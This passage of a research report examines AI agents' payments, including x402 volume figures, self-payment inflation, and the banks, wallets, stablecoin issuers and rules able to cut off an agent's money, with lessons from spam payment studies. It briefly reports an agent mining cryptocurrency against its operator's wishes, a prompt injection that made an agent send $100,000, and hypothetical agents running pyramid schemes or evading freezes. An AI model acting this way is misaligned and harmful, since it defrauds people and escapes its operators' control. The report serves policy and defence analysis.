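| Ling and colleagues | Known facilitators on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Chainalysis, in FintecDaily | x402 on several blockchains, up to September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |
| Hodge | Known facilitators on three blockchains since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
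| Bitquery | All signed USDC authorisations on five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Bitquery's total is the largest because it includes every USDC transfer made with a signed authorisation. x402 uses this method, but so do shops, trading venues and bridges (services that move coins between blockchains). One bridge accounted for 88 per cent of the money moved in August. Without it, the total falls to $317 million, much of which is still unrelated to AI agents.

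Ling and colleagues measured how much the totals depend on which transfers are counted. Over 280 days, Base recorded 140.3 million transfers with signed authorisations, worth $772.1 million. Counting only transfers submitted by a known x402 facilitator excluded less than 3 per cent of the payments but 94 per cent of the value.

Chainalysis counted only x402 payments and totalled them from the start, whereas Bitquery counted a single month. Chainalysis's figure for Base is surprisingly low, given that Ling and colleagues had already found 136.7 million payments there by 23 June and Bitquery counted another 9.7 million in August. Chainalysis probably excludes some payments that the others include.

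Its data suggest that most of the wallets are spending money their developers gave them. According to Grigera Naón, developers typically fund them with stablecoins, and about 90 per cent of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days. In late 2025 the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit, but by the third quarter of 2026 it did so within 18 minutes. FintecDaily reports that model use was the largest category of purchase, followed by data and search. Some of the later deposits could be an agent's own earnings, but if most are top-ups from developers, blocking these agents' income would do little to stop them.

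### Payments that never leave the group

A payment count can also include people paying themselves. To find out how common this was, Ling and colleagues identified the wallet that had signed each payment, where its money had come from, and where the recipient sent the money afterwards. They grouped wallets that had the same unusual source of funds, or whose addresses shared a pattern unlikely to arise by chance. They treated exchanges as boundaries, so that two strangers who had bought coins at the same exchange did not end up in one group. Then they sorted every payment into three classes:

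| Class | Meaning | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money circulates in a group and never leaves | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to the same group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any group linked to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. In one group with internal payments, the receiving wallet took in $415,765 and returned 98 per cent of it to the wallet that had funded the payers. Internal payments are not necessarily deceptive, since a company that holds wallets for its customers' agents could produce the same pattern while selling them something real.

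The value that passed between independent parties therefore lies between $187,861 and $20.26 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached services in Coinbase's public catalogue. The upper figure is everything that Ling and colleagues could not prove fictitious, and it falls to $12.84 million without internal payments. The true value could be below even the lower figure, because some payers and sellers may be connected in ways the blockchain does not show.

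Inflating the number of payments cost almost nothing. Facilitators paid the blockchain's fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. There was also an incentive to inflate the number, since public rankings list services by number of payments and publicity for some cryptocurrencies cites payment volume.

The largest sustained fall in payments began on 1 January 2026, the day the leading facilitator started charging a fee per payment. Some of the groups were closing down at about the same time, so the fee may not have caused the whole fall. Still, the timing suggests that an intermediary might discourage large volumes of nearly worthless payments by charging for them, without deciding which accounts to block. A fee would deter an agent much less if it made a few large sales.

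### What sellers take in

These records also show roughly what sellers earn. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 resources for sale on Base in Coinbase's catalogue, but the listings led to only 811 addresses for receiving payment. Of these, 624 had received at least one payment, and 249 had earned at least $10. The median lifetime income among the 624 was $3.96.

Bitquery also found modest earnings in a later and broader count. Among 54,383 addresses that took a payment on Base in August 2026, the median received $2.50 that month, which would keep an average agent running for 11 days at iLands' prices. Fewer than 6 per cent of the sellers that received a payment in July received another in August.

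Busier sellers were much more likely to keep trading. About 1,300 sellers received ten or more payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still trading in August, as were 97 per cent of those with at least 1,000 payments. If harmful agents came to rely on x402 income, an investigator could start with these busier sellers, who are far fewer. An agent could make that harder by spreading its sales over many addresses, as some payers already do with their payments.

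None of these figures directly measures what agents earn, because a seller on x402 may be an AI agent or a company that charges for weather data.

### Telling an agent from a script

Identifying which payers are agents is just as hard, because a scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent. Bitquery avoids the problem by defining "agent" as any software that pays without a person's approval. Hodge tried to estimate how much of the money came from AI agents.

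Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million of the original $52.7 million, nearly all of it in USDC. He then used two tests to identify agents. The looser test counted a payer as an agent if its payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required that this pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or buy from more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5 per cent of the remaining total under the looser test, or about $1.9 million, and 0.6 per cent under the stricter one, or about $154,000. Hodge estimates that agents have recently spent only $5,000 to $11,000 a month on x402.

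Both tests assume that an agent shops around while a script repeats the same payment. Hodge acknowledges that many agents may do one job and pay one service the same price every time, in which case he has undercounted them. The tests can also count a simple script as an agent, because its payments can vary if the seller charges by usage.

Two flows made up 83 per cent of what Bitquery counted as agents' payments. In the first, one wallet on Base made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices that averaged under a cent. In the second, a few hundred addresses on Polygon made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. The first flow has the small, varying amounts that Hodge's looser test requires, while the second fails that test because its price never changes. We can't tell from either pattern whether an AI model was making the decisions.

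Ling and colleagues also found that wallets paying for advertised services tended to be busy at some hours and quiet at others, as they would be if people initiated the requests. Wallets in the fictitious and internal groups paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock. But a self-funding agent that no person directs might also work day and night, so filtering out constant payers could remove the agents that regulators worry about.

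Registers do not yet make it possible to identify the agents behind most payers. ASPERN's public tracker, *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, links only 584 of the 39,843 payers it has recorded, or 1.5 per cent, to a named agent.

Trials avoid this problem because the experimenters know which model is acting and can see what it spends. But they choose the business, supply the starting funds and decide when to stop, all of which can affect the results. Bottleneck Labs' agent might have done better if it had run for a month with a working payment card, and paying rent might have hurt the results of Anthropic's shop.

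A platform that hosts agents could provide more data on their earnings and spending than trials or blockchains can. iLands can see which accounts are agents, what they earn on the platform and how much computing they use. Tang's post gives the agents' average spending but not their average income, which is also needed to tell whether they break even.

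## Rules and technical controls: who can block an agent's money now

Most intermediaries know much less about an agent than iLands does. A bank knows who holds a card but not what an agent will do with its purchases. A model provider can read an agent's instructions but may know nothing about its income. The table covers the United States as of December 2026. Every US company in it must obey court orders and sanctions, so the fourth column lists only additional duties, none of which is specific to AI agents.

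| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can refuse | What else it must refuse | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing bank | Cardholder, merchant and amount | Any card purchase | Cardholders it cannot identify | Seconds, during authorisation |
| Acquiring bank | The merchant and its sales | A merchant's account or payout | Merchants it cannot identify | By the next payout |
| x402 facilitator | Both addresses, the amount and the price list | Payments sent through it | Nothing clearly | Seconds, before submission |
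| Wallet provider | The agent's balance and payments | Payments over a limit | Customers who fail anti-money-laundering checks, if it holds their funds | Before the agent pays |
| Stablecoin issuer | Every transfer of its coin, but few names | All use of its coin by an address | Direct customers who fail anti-money-laundering checks | Minutes once it decides, but a court order may take weeks |
| Merchant or website | The visitor's account and behaviour | The sale | Nothing in general | At once |
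| Model provider | The account, prompts and outputs | Access to the model | Nothing in general | At once |
| Server host | The account and network traffic | The server | Nothing in general | At once |

### Card payments and signed mandates

When an agent asks to pay by card, the issuing bank needs to know whether the cardholder agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard announced in September 2025, records that agreement in mandates, which the user signs with a secret key.

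Suppose a purchasing agent at one of the building firms in the earlier example finds the $20 subscription. If the firm's manager is at her screen, she sees the item, price and payee and signs a mandate for only that purchase. If she is away, the agent relies on a mandate she signed beforehand, which might let it buy one summary service for up to $25 a month before the end of March. Another record shows the card network and the issuing bank that an agent is involved and whether a person was present.

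Changing the price or payee afterwards would invalidate the signature, so in a dispute the bank can compare the order with what the manager approved. The mandate doesn't settle who pays for a mistake. Visa points out that if a malicious prompt redirects an agent's spending, responsibility could fall on the user, the platform that ran the agent, the model's developer or the merchant. A redirected purchase may also be within the limits the user signed.

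The card networks have their own programmes. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their requests to a merchant's website so the merchant can tell approved agents from other automated traffic. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay give an agent a substitute card number with limits the cardholder sets, and the bank can cancel that number without cancelling the card. In June Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines. The company expects agents to buy services from one another continuously, sometimes for fractions of a cent (Adebayo, 2026, *AI agents are learning to spend money*).

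All these schemes identify the agent that buys. In the example, the developer's agent is the seller, and the manager's mandate doesn't show that software runs the business. The main control on the income from its sales is still the acquiring bank's check of the developer.

The schemes could do more to restrict an agent whose operator has left. Once its old mandates expired, nobody would be there to sign new ones. Unless the agent controlled the operator's signing key, it could no longer buy anything that required a mandate, even if it kept earning money.

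### Facilitators and wallet limits

US law gives x402 facilitators few clear duties. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* explains that the rules on money transmission developed around human intermediaries that control other people's funds. These intermediaries need a licence in every state where they operate and must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering. A facilitator never holds the money, so it can argue that these rules do not cover it.

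Some payments have no facilitator. The payment company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol in March 2026. Visa, which contributed to the protocol, describes it as a two-party design. The protocol settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. It can also settle in ordinary money, which would bring a payment company back into the transaction.

A wallet provider can act before the agent signs anything, for example by limiting the size of each payment. A limit of $1,000 would have stopped two transfers that Marino and Juels describe. An agent called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to an attacker who had inserted a command into its input.

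In August the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced Cloudflare Wallets, which are meant to give agents a stablecoin balance and spending limits. At the time, users could only claim a wallet name. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) notes that the limits apply to each payment separately. The application that uses the wallet has to judge a series of payments as a whole.

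If a wallet's only rule is that no payment may exceed $5, an agent can still spend $4,000 in a thousand payments of $4. A daily cap would prevent that but would not reveal what the spending was for. The agent might buy a list of business email addresses, a web domain and an hour of a bulk-mailing service, each for less than $5 from a reputable seller. Only someone who saw the three purchases together, and perhaps the messages as well, would suspect phishing.

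Spending limits mainly protect the operator from the agent's mistakes. An operator who wants the agent to commit fraud can raise them. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that require a second signature from a person or a more trusted agent, but someone has to choose to install those too. They also warn that an agent might learn to use cryptocurrency without its developer giving it a wallet. Such an agent could create a self-custodied wallet, which has no provider to impose limits.

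### Merchants and banks that turn agents away

Some companies refuse agents. In September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop online, and Amazon blocked it two weeks later. According to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026), Amazon complained that Meta had not told it about the service and that Muse did not identify itself as an AI agent. Meta replied that Muse had no access to passwords or payment methods and that users approved every transaction. Amazon could not confirm this because the safeguards operated inside Muse. JPMorgan Chase has also barred outside agents from its customers' accounts, citing liability and the difficulty of verifying who an agent represents.

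Neither company needed a court order or evidence of harm, so both could act quickly. But such a ban only works on agents that can be recognised as agents, and harmful ones have the most reason to pass as people. Exclusion from a bank also restricts an agent more than exclusion from a shop, because an agent that Amazon turns away can buy elsewhere, while one that cannot use its operator's bank account loses access to the money in it.

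### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

A stablecoin runs on a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that records how many coins each address holds. Many issuers kept some control over their contracts when they designed them. The process is described in FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule from FinCEN and the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers US sanctions. A typical freeze goes like this:

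1. An investigator connects an address with a crime.
2. A court or federal agency orders the issuer to act against that address.
3. The issuer adds the address to a list of blocked addresses in the smart contract.
4. The contract rejects any further transfer involving the address. The holder still has the coins but cannot spend or redeem them.
5. If the order requires it, the issuer destroys ("burns") the coins and issues the same number to a wallet that the government controls. Issuers have also reissued coins to return money to victims.

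The damage a freeze does to an agent depends on how much money the agent keeps at the address. The agent in the earlier model earned $100 a day and had $40 left after costs. Suppose it takes all its income in stablecoins, and an issuer freezes its address every ten days. If it has $500 there each time, it loses an average of $50 a day, which is more than its profit, but if it has $50 there, it loses $5 a day and remains profitable. Moving to a new address costs it almost nothing, whereas a new platform account in the model cost $150.

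Speed therefore matters, and most of the delay comes from steps 1 and 2. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) praises centres in Hong Kong and Singapore where bank staff and police sit side by side and stop scam payments before the money leaves. Stablecoin issuers could join such centres, though someone would still have to identify the address.

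### What the GENIUS Act requires

The Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act (GENIUS Act), passed in 2025, takes effect on 18 January 2027. The issuers it covers must then be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions, and may issue coins only if they can and will obey lawful orders. Such an order comes from a federal court or agency and must specify the coins or account with reasonable precision. FinCEN and OFAC would count a blockchain address as an account for this purpose.

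Regulators have not finished the detailed rules. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC finalised its requirements on reserves, redemption and risk management in October but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking. FinCEN and OFAC had proposed rules on both in April. According to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, these would take effect 12 months after they are final, so they are unlikely to apply before late 2027.

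The April proposal distinguishes the primary market, where an issuer deals directly with a customer, from the secondary market, where coins pass between other parties. Issuers currently have few direct customers, mostly exchanges and other large firms. An agent that earns stablecoins from its own customers operates entirely on the secondary market.

Issuers would have to be able to freeze coins on the secondary market and obey orders about them. They would not have to decide whether a transfer there was illegal, monitor transfers for their own sake, or report suspicious ones. The regulators took a similar approach to identity checks in June. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that they proposed checks on direct customers only and provisionally rejected a "global" requirement as unfeasible.

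FinCEN and OFAC accept that most illicit use of stablecoins takes place on the secondary market. They decided not to require issuers to report on that market because an issuer can see its coins move without knowing who is moving them or why. A requirement would force issuers to monitor transfers worldwide, and they might send in many useless reports to avoid criticism. Issuers may still report voluntarily, with legal protection, but under these rules they would mostly stop agents that someone else had already identified.

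Sanctions are the main exception. A US company can be liable for dealing with a sanctioned person even unknowingly, so issuers have good reason to search for addresses linked to such people. But sanctions may not work against an agent that nobody owns, because the emergency powers law behind many of them covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A court order that names the agent's address would avoid the question of who owns the agent.

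### Assets with no issuer

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them. Some stablecoins can't be frozen either, including DAI, whose smart contract has no freeze function. A freeze also affects only one coin, so an agent with frozen USDC could still spend any ether at the same address.

With such assets, defenders have to rely more on exchanges, where an agent or its suppliers might swap them for ordinary money. In July, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, called on governments to apply their rules to platforms that describe themselves as decentralised but are not (PYMNTS, *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules*, 2026). A platform with nobody in charge would still be hard to regulate.

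In the United States, by contrast, FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to collect identity details on smaller cross-border transfers and to apply the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The proposal would have lowered the threshold from $3,000 to $250, which is still far above a typical agent payment.

Since December 2024, exchanges and custodial wallets in the European Union have had to send identity details with cryptocurrency transfers of any size. The rule does not cover payments between two self-custodied wallets, such as a one-cent x402 sale.

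The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, has addressed agents more directly. In June it called on financial institutions to create safeguards against risks from AI, including agents, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). The board's recommendations are not binding, so this one does not oblige anyone to block an agent's payments.

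### Know your agent

Proposed "know your agent" (KYA) checks are meant to tie each agent to a responsible party. Gong lists what a counterparty would want to know: who authorised an action, what limits applied, whom the agent chose to deal with, whether the seller delivered, and how to reconstruct events afterwards. These answers can be hard to get because an agent may use one company's model, another's wallet and a third's data, and may pass part of the job to another agent.

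ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Each registration creates a numbered token that points to a file with the agent's name, description and web addresses. Separate registries hold customers' feedback and the results of outside checks on the agent's work.

A registration shows that whoever controlled a blockchain account published a file describing the agent. It does not prove that the description is true, that the agent is harmless or that anyone has verified the operator's identity. The token can also change hands, so a buyer could acquire an agent's good reputation with it. An operator whose agent gets a bad reputation can register it again under a new number.

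Registration is also voluntary, and the agents of most concern are the least likely to be registered. A fraudster has no reason to register an agent under his own name. An agent that acts against its operator's wishes, like the one that mined cryptocurrency at Alibaba, may use a wallet that nobody has declared. Even a valid entry may not lead to a living person if the agent's operator has died.

Know-your-customer (KYC) law makes banks turn away customers who won't identify themselves. Without a similar rule for merchants, facilitators or hosts, know-your-agent (KYA) checks would be voluntary. The identity-verification company Proof has built a tool they could use, called x401. According to Daodu, it lets a website require proof of whom an agent represents, backed by a government ID and a biometric signature, before approving a transaction. Unidentified agents could switch to other sellers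 if only some required this, but if nearly all did, honest people who lack the right documents would lose access too.

Even if checks were reliable, it would still be unclear who should run them. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime concluded at its October summit that no institution is responsible for identifying who controls a cryptocurrency wallet. It also warned that criminals are using AI to defeat the identity checks that financial firms run on new customers.

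### What sellers of computing and models must know

Server hosts have few duties to find out who is behind an agent. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, applies to financial institutions, and no comparable general law covers hosts. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but a proposal is not binding. Sanctions do apply to US hosts, as they do to stablecoin issuers.

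A customer's payment method affects what a host learns about them. A card payment links the customer to a cardholder whose identity a bank has checked, while a stablecoin payment may give the host only a wallet address. Marino and Juels warn that an honest seller might supply computing to a harmful agent without knowing that the customer is an agent.

Model providers can learn much more about what an agent is doing than payment companies can. A payment company sees that the agent bought a mailing service, but the model provider can see the phishing message it is writing. The provider can then revoke the agent's access without a court order. Some providers also check identities. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government ID before they could use some of its advanced models in their own software. An agent that runs an open-weight model on a rented server avoids these checks,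 and no model provider receives its prompts.

### The case against giving agents cryptocurrency

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency gives agents ways to do harm that ordinary money does not. In their main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. They trace the danger to four properties of blockchains: sovereignty, immutability, pseudonymity and trustless transactions.

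Most agent payments now use assets and services that someone can block. Nearly all the value passing through known x402 facilitators is in USDC, and much of it buys models and data from companies that can refuse a customer. With sovereignty, where no bank or government can halt a transaction, the agent could keep collecting money after everyone knew about the scheme.

Marino and Juels concede that freezes and exchanges' identity checks weaken their case. They respond that users can turn to exchanges and issuers with laxer checks, and that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite the freezes. The reply holds for today's agents, but it may not hold for long under enforcement, because most of their developers have had no reason to avoid USDC, and an operator who expected a freeze would have a reason. Switching to another asset would still be a disadvantage if fewer customers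 and suppliers accepted it.

Because of immutability, nobody can reverse a payment or delete most smart contracts, so the pyramid scheme could attract victims long after the agent had stopped. Stablecoins are again a partial exception, because an issuer can burn stolen coins, reissue them to the victims, and freeze the scheme's address to stop it from taking more of that coin. Marino and Juels also propose building kill switches into contracts that agents create. That would help with an agent's mistakes, but an agent or operator set on fraud would leave the switch out, and the scheme could keep collecting ether.

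The third property, pseudonymity, is harder to counter. An issuer can freeze an address without knowing who owns it, and anyone can follow the payments on a public blockchain, but someone first has to notice that something is wrong. Victims of a pyramid scheme will eventually complain, whereas the hypothetical agent that pays for cyberattacks by trading earns its money without victims. Marino and Juels add that if observers cannot tell agents' transactions from people's, they cannot measure how much harm agents do or decide how strict the controls should be.

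Trustless transactions let strangers deal with each other without relying on each other's honesty. A smart contract can hold a reward and release it automatically when someone completes a task. Marino and Juels fear that agents could recruit criminals this way, since the criminals would be sure of payment even though they couldn't go to court to get it. However, the contract must be able to confirm that the task is complete, which rules out many jobs.

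Everyday agent payments hardly need this property, since the buyer of a one-cent summary risks only one cent. If an agent offered a criminal reward in USDC, Circle could freeze the money before anyone collected it. A reward in ether would stay on offer until someone met the conditions or the contract expired.

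## Spam studies that followed the money to the bank

One of the best-documented trials of payment cut-offs involved the businesses behind email spam. Between 2008 and 2012, a group of computer scientists, many of them at the University of California, San Diego, traced spam from the message to the bank that took the customer's money, then recorded what happened when brand owners asked the card networks to act against the sellers.

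### Counting sales from inside a botnet

Early estimates of spammers' income were largely guesswork, because outsiders didn't know how many messages led to a sale. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured the share that did by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control). Storm's operator sent orders through relay machines. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the spam to point to their own copy of the advertised pharmacy. Visitors could fill a basket, but the checkout returned an error.

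Over 26 days, the machines connected to these relays received instructions to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages, of which about 82.7 million reached a mail server. The messages led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or one purchase attempt for every 12.4 million messages. The attempted purchases totalled $2,731.88. The relays handled only about 1.5 per cent of Storm's network, so Kanich and colleagues estimated that the whole campaign brought in roughly $7,000 a day. They warned against applying the purchase rate to other campaigns because 28 is a small sample.

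Spam delivery cost just under $80 per million messages at the time, so a customer would have paid more than $25,000 to send these messages, about nine times what they brought in. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves rather than for a customer. The operators also got their computing for free, because other Storm messages tricked people into installing its software. The researchers estimated that this added 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day.

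### From domain names to banks

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the stage of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, and linked the sites to 45 affiliate programmes selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. These programmes supply the shop pages, take the payments and arrange delivery. Independent advertisers, including spammers, bring in customers for a commission, typically 30 to 50 per cent. If a bank stops serving a programme, every spammer who works for it loses income.

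To identify the banks, the researchers attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 settled. The card issuer's records identified the acquiring bank each time, and only 13 banks appeared. Three of them served the programmes behind more than 95 per cent of the spam. That figure measures share of spam rather than sales, and was calculated on the assumption that all of a programme's sites used the same bank. The test purchases supported that assumption with two small exceptions.

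Concentration alone does not create a chokepoint. A single Russian registrar had registered almost 40 per cent of the domains, but a seller could move to another registrar within minutes. Merchant accounts were much harder to replace:

| Resource | Who could supply another | Cost of replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 in bulk | Minutes |
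| Web server | Thousands of hosts, or millions of hijacked computers | From about $30 a month | Available on demand |
| Merchant account | The few banks willing to take high-risk sellers | Set-up fees, plus any money the old bank keeps | Five days to several weeks |

Opening a new merchant account takes time because the bank, the card network and usually a payment processor all have to approve the seller. There are thousands of banks, but most refuse businesses likely to bring fines and chargebacks. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for four months after the main study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but the researchers found only one bank they had not already seen.

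They proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain payments to blacklisted acquiring banks, much as they already did with some online gambling. A few test purchases could update the list faster than a seller could find a new bank. The card networks instead put pressure on the acquiring banks.

### Test purchases and complaints

In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk merchants, tightened its conditions for the banks that served them and raised its fines. Brand owners and card networks had also agreed on a faster complaint process, in which a brand owner would buy something from a suspect site and send the evidence to the card network. The network would then find the acquiring bank and tell it to deal with the merchant or face a fine. A bank that kept breaking the rules could lose the right to serve merchants.

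In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the effect of complaints on the accounts that affiliate programmes used to take payments. Over two years they attempted 676 purchases from 40 programmes, and the 429 that succeeded went through 30 banks. They also learned the dates of about 170 complaints against the accounts of more than 25 programmes. In all but a handful of cases, their purchases stopped going through the account within 30 days of a complaint.

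Accounts also disappear for other reasons, so McCoy and colleagues compared what happened after the loss of an account with and without a known complaint:

| Next purchases from the same programme | No known complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Succeeded through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded again | 18% | 21% |

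Complaints usually forced a programme to change banks. Most programmes found a new one, but the move was expensive. Acquiring banks commonly held back 10 per cent of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a seller that lost its account would probably lose that money. McCoy and colleagues estimate that such losses could often exceed $1 million.

The results differed sharply between software and medicines. From November 2011 a large software maker complained about the accounts of every programme that sold pirated software, and again whenever one opened a new account, so a bank that accepted such a seller could expect a complaint almost at once. Of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, 6 were followed by no further successful purchases. One forum member wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for pirated software) and a week later reported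 that all the programmes had closed, though at least two were still selling.

Only 4 of the 32 pharmacy accounts with complaints, or 13 per cent, were followed by no further successful purchase. The figure was 18 per cent for pharmacy accounts without a known complaint, so complaints did not appear to drive more pharmacies out of business. The numbers are small, the brand owners chose their targets, and a failed purchase could also mean that the shop had recognised the researchers. Even so, the contrast suggests that persistence mattered, because the complaints against pharmacies were less comprehensive.

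### How the sellers adapted

Many sellers tried to stop investigators from completing purchases, because only a completed purchase would reveal the bank. Fourteen pharmacy programmes phoned new customers before taking their money, and some later asked for identity documents or a prescription. These checks also drove away real customers. An advertiser for one programme that had begun asking for photo identification said only about 10 per cent of orders were going through.

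Others exploited the rule that only a brand's owner could report a shop for selling the brand without permission. Two programmes that sold pirated software dropped the complaining company's products, continued to sell other pirated brands and kept their banks. Some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic equivalents, although American customers were less likely to recognise the names.

The sellers' third response was to lie to the banks. Card payments carry a code for the merchant's type of business, and in 2010 close to 90 per cent of the pharmacy payments had the right one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, mislabelling rose to almost half of payments and then to about 70 per cent. One software programme took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Disguised accounts helped sellers get past the new restrictions but left them more exposed, because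 many banks closed such accounts as soon as they learned of them, even without a complaint from a brand owner.

Few sellers managed to do without cards. Some pharmacies tried money transfers, bank debits or cash on delivery, and some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues report that by all accounts the software sellers' attempts failed. Customers could easily go to another shop that still took cards.

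### What sellers earned and what spam cost everyone else

Feuding Russian pharmacy programmes hacked one another, and their leaked records show how much room these businesses had to absorb such losses. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2012) analysed more than $185 million in sales by three programmes, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion. They found their own earlier test purchases in the databases, which is good evidence that the records were genuine.

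RX-Promotion's accounts for March to September 2010 are the most detailed:

| Item | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Commissions to advertisers | 38.1% |
| Goods and shipping | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Other costs of individual sales | 1.9% |
| Overheads, including staff, fines, servers and domains | 12.8% |
| Profit | 16.3% |

Payment processing cost almost six times as much as domains and servers together, which fits the finding that banking was the scarce resource. According to internal messages, GlavMed and SpamIt made a profit of 10 to 20 per cent of revenue.

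The leak could also be used to check an earlier method of estimating a hidden seller's income. *Show Me the Money*, by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, had estimated sales from the rise in order numbers between paired test orders. The method overestimated the number of completed orders but underestimated their average value. These errors largely cancelled out, so the revenue estimates were within about 13 per cent of the true figures. An auditor may therefore be able to estimate a seller's income from a few purchases if the seller numbers its orders in sequence.

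Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The costs include time lost to unwanted messages, important mail lost in junk folders, and more than five times the server capacity that email would otherwise need, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Hern (2012) in *The economics of spam*. In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) put the loss to society at $100 for each dollar of spammers' profit, three times the ratio for car theft.

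On these figures, cutting off a dollar of spam revenue could prevent far more than a dollar of harm. But the first cuts would save proportionally less, because email companies would still need their filters while any large spammer remained.

### How many payments must fail

The break-even condition can show how many card payments would have to fail before a campaign stopped paying. Let s be the number of attempted purchases per million messages, c the spammer's commission on each sale, and d the cost of writing and sending a million messages. If a fraction a of the payments succeed, the spammer's profit per million messages is a × s × c − d. The campaign breaks even when:

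a = d / (s × c)

Kanich and colleagues' figures give s = 0.081 orders per million messages and an average basket of about $98. With a 50 per cent commission, c is about $49 per order, so a million messages earn the spammer $3.93 if every payment succeeds. Sending them at the retail price of $80 per million would lose money even if no payment failed. Suppose instead that the spammer owns a botnet and spends $2 per million messages, half on sending them and half on writing and varying the text. The campaign then becomes unprofitable if more than 49 per cent of payments fail.

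Language models can change both the cost of writing spam and the response to it. The table uses illustrative costs, like the $2 above: sending still costs $1 per million messages, a model can write shared text for almost nothing, and it can write separate messages for each recipient at a fiftieth of a cent each.

| Campaign | Cost per million messages | Commission per million if all payments succeed | Payment failures needed to remove the profit |
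|---|---|---|---|
| People write shared text | $2 | $3.93 | 49% |
| A model writes shared text | $1 | $3.93 | 75% |
| A model writes each message, same response | $201 | $3.93 | None, already unprofitable |
| A model writes each message, 100 times the response | $201 | $393 | 49% |
| A model writes each message, 1,000 times the response | $201 | $3,930 | 95% |

Cheaper writing makes payment controls less effective, but a spammer who buys a separate text for every recipient needs a much higher response rate to cover the cost. A language model could raise sales a great deal by getting more messages past spam filters, since Gmail let only about one pharmacy message in 15,000 into the inbox in Kanich and colleagues' tests. But filtering also depends on the sender, and email companies can use language models too.

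The iLands agents that emailed strangers sold their own services for about $20 and shared none of the money with an affiliate programme. At the costs above, such an agent would break even with one sale per 100,000 individually written messages. If half its payments failed, it would need one order per 50,000. Storm's spam drew one attempted purchase per 12.4 million messages.

Affiliate programmes had more costs to cover than the spammers did. At RX-Promotion, the costs of individual sales took 70.8 per cent of revenue, and overheads took another 12.8 per cent. If card refusals reduced sales but not overheads, losing 56 per cent of sales would wipe out the programme's profit. If its banks also kept 10 per cent of the remaining revenue, a 33 per cent loss would be enough.

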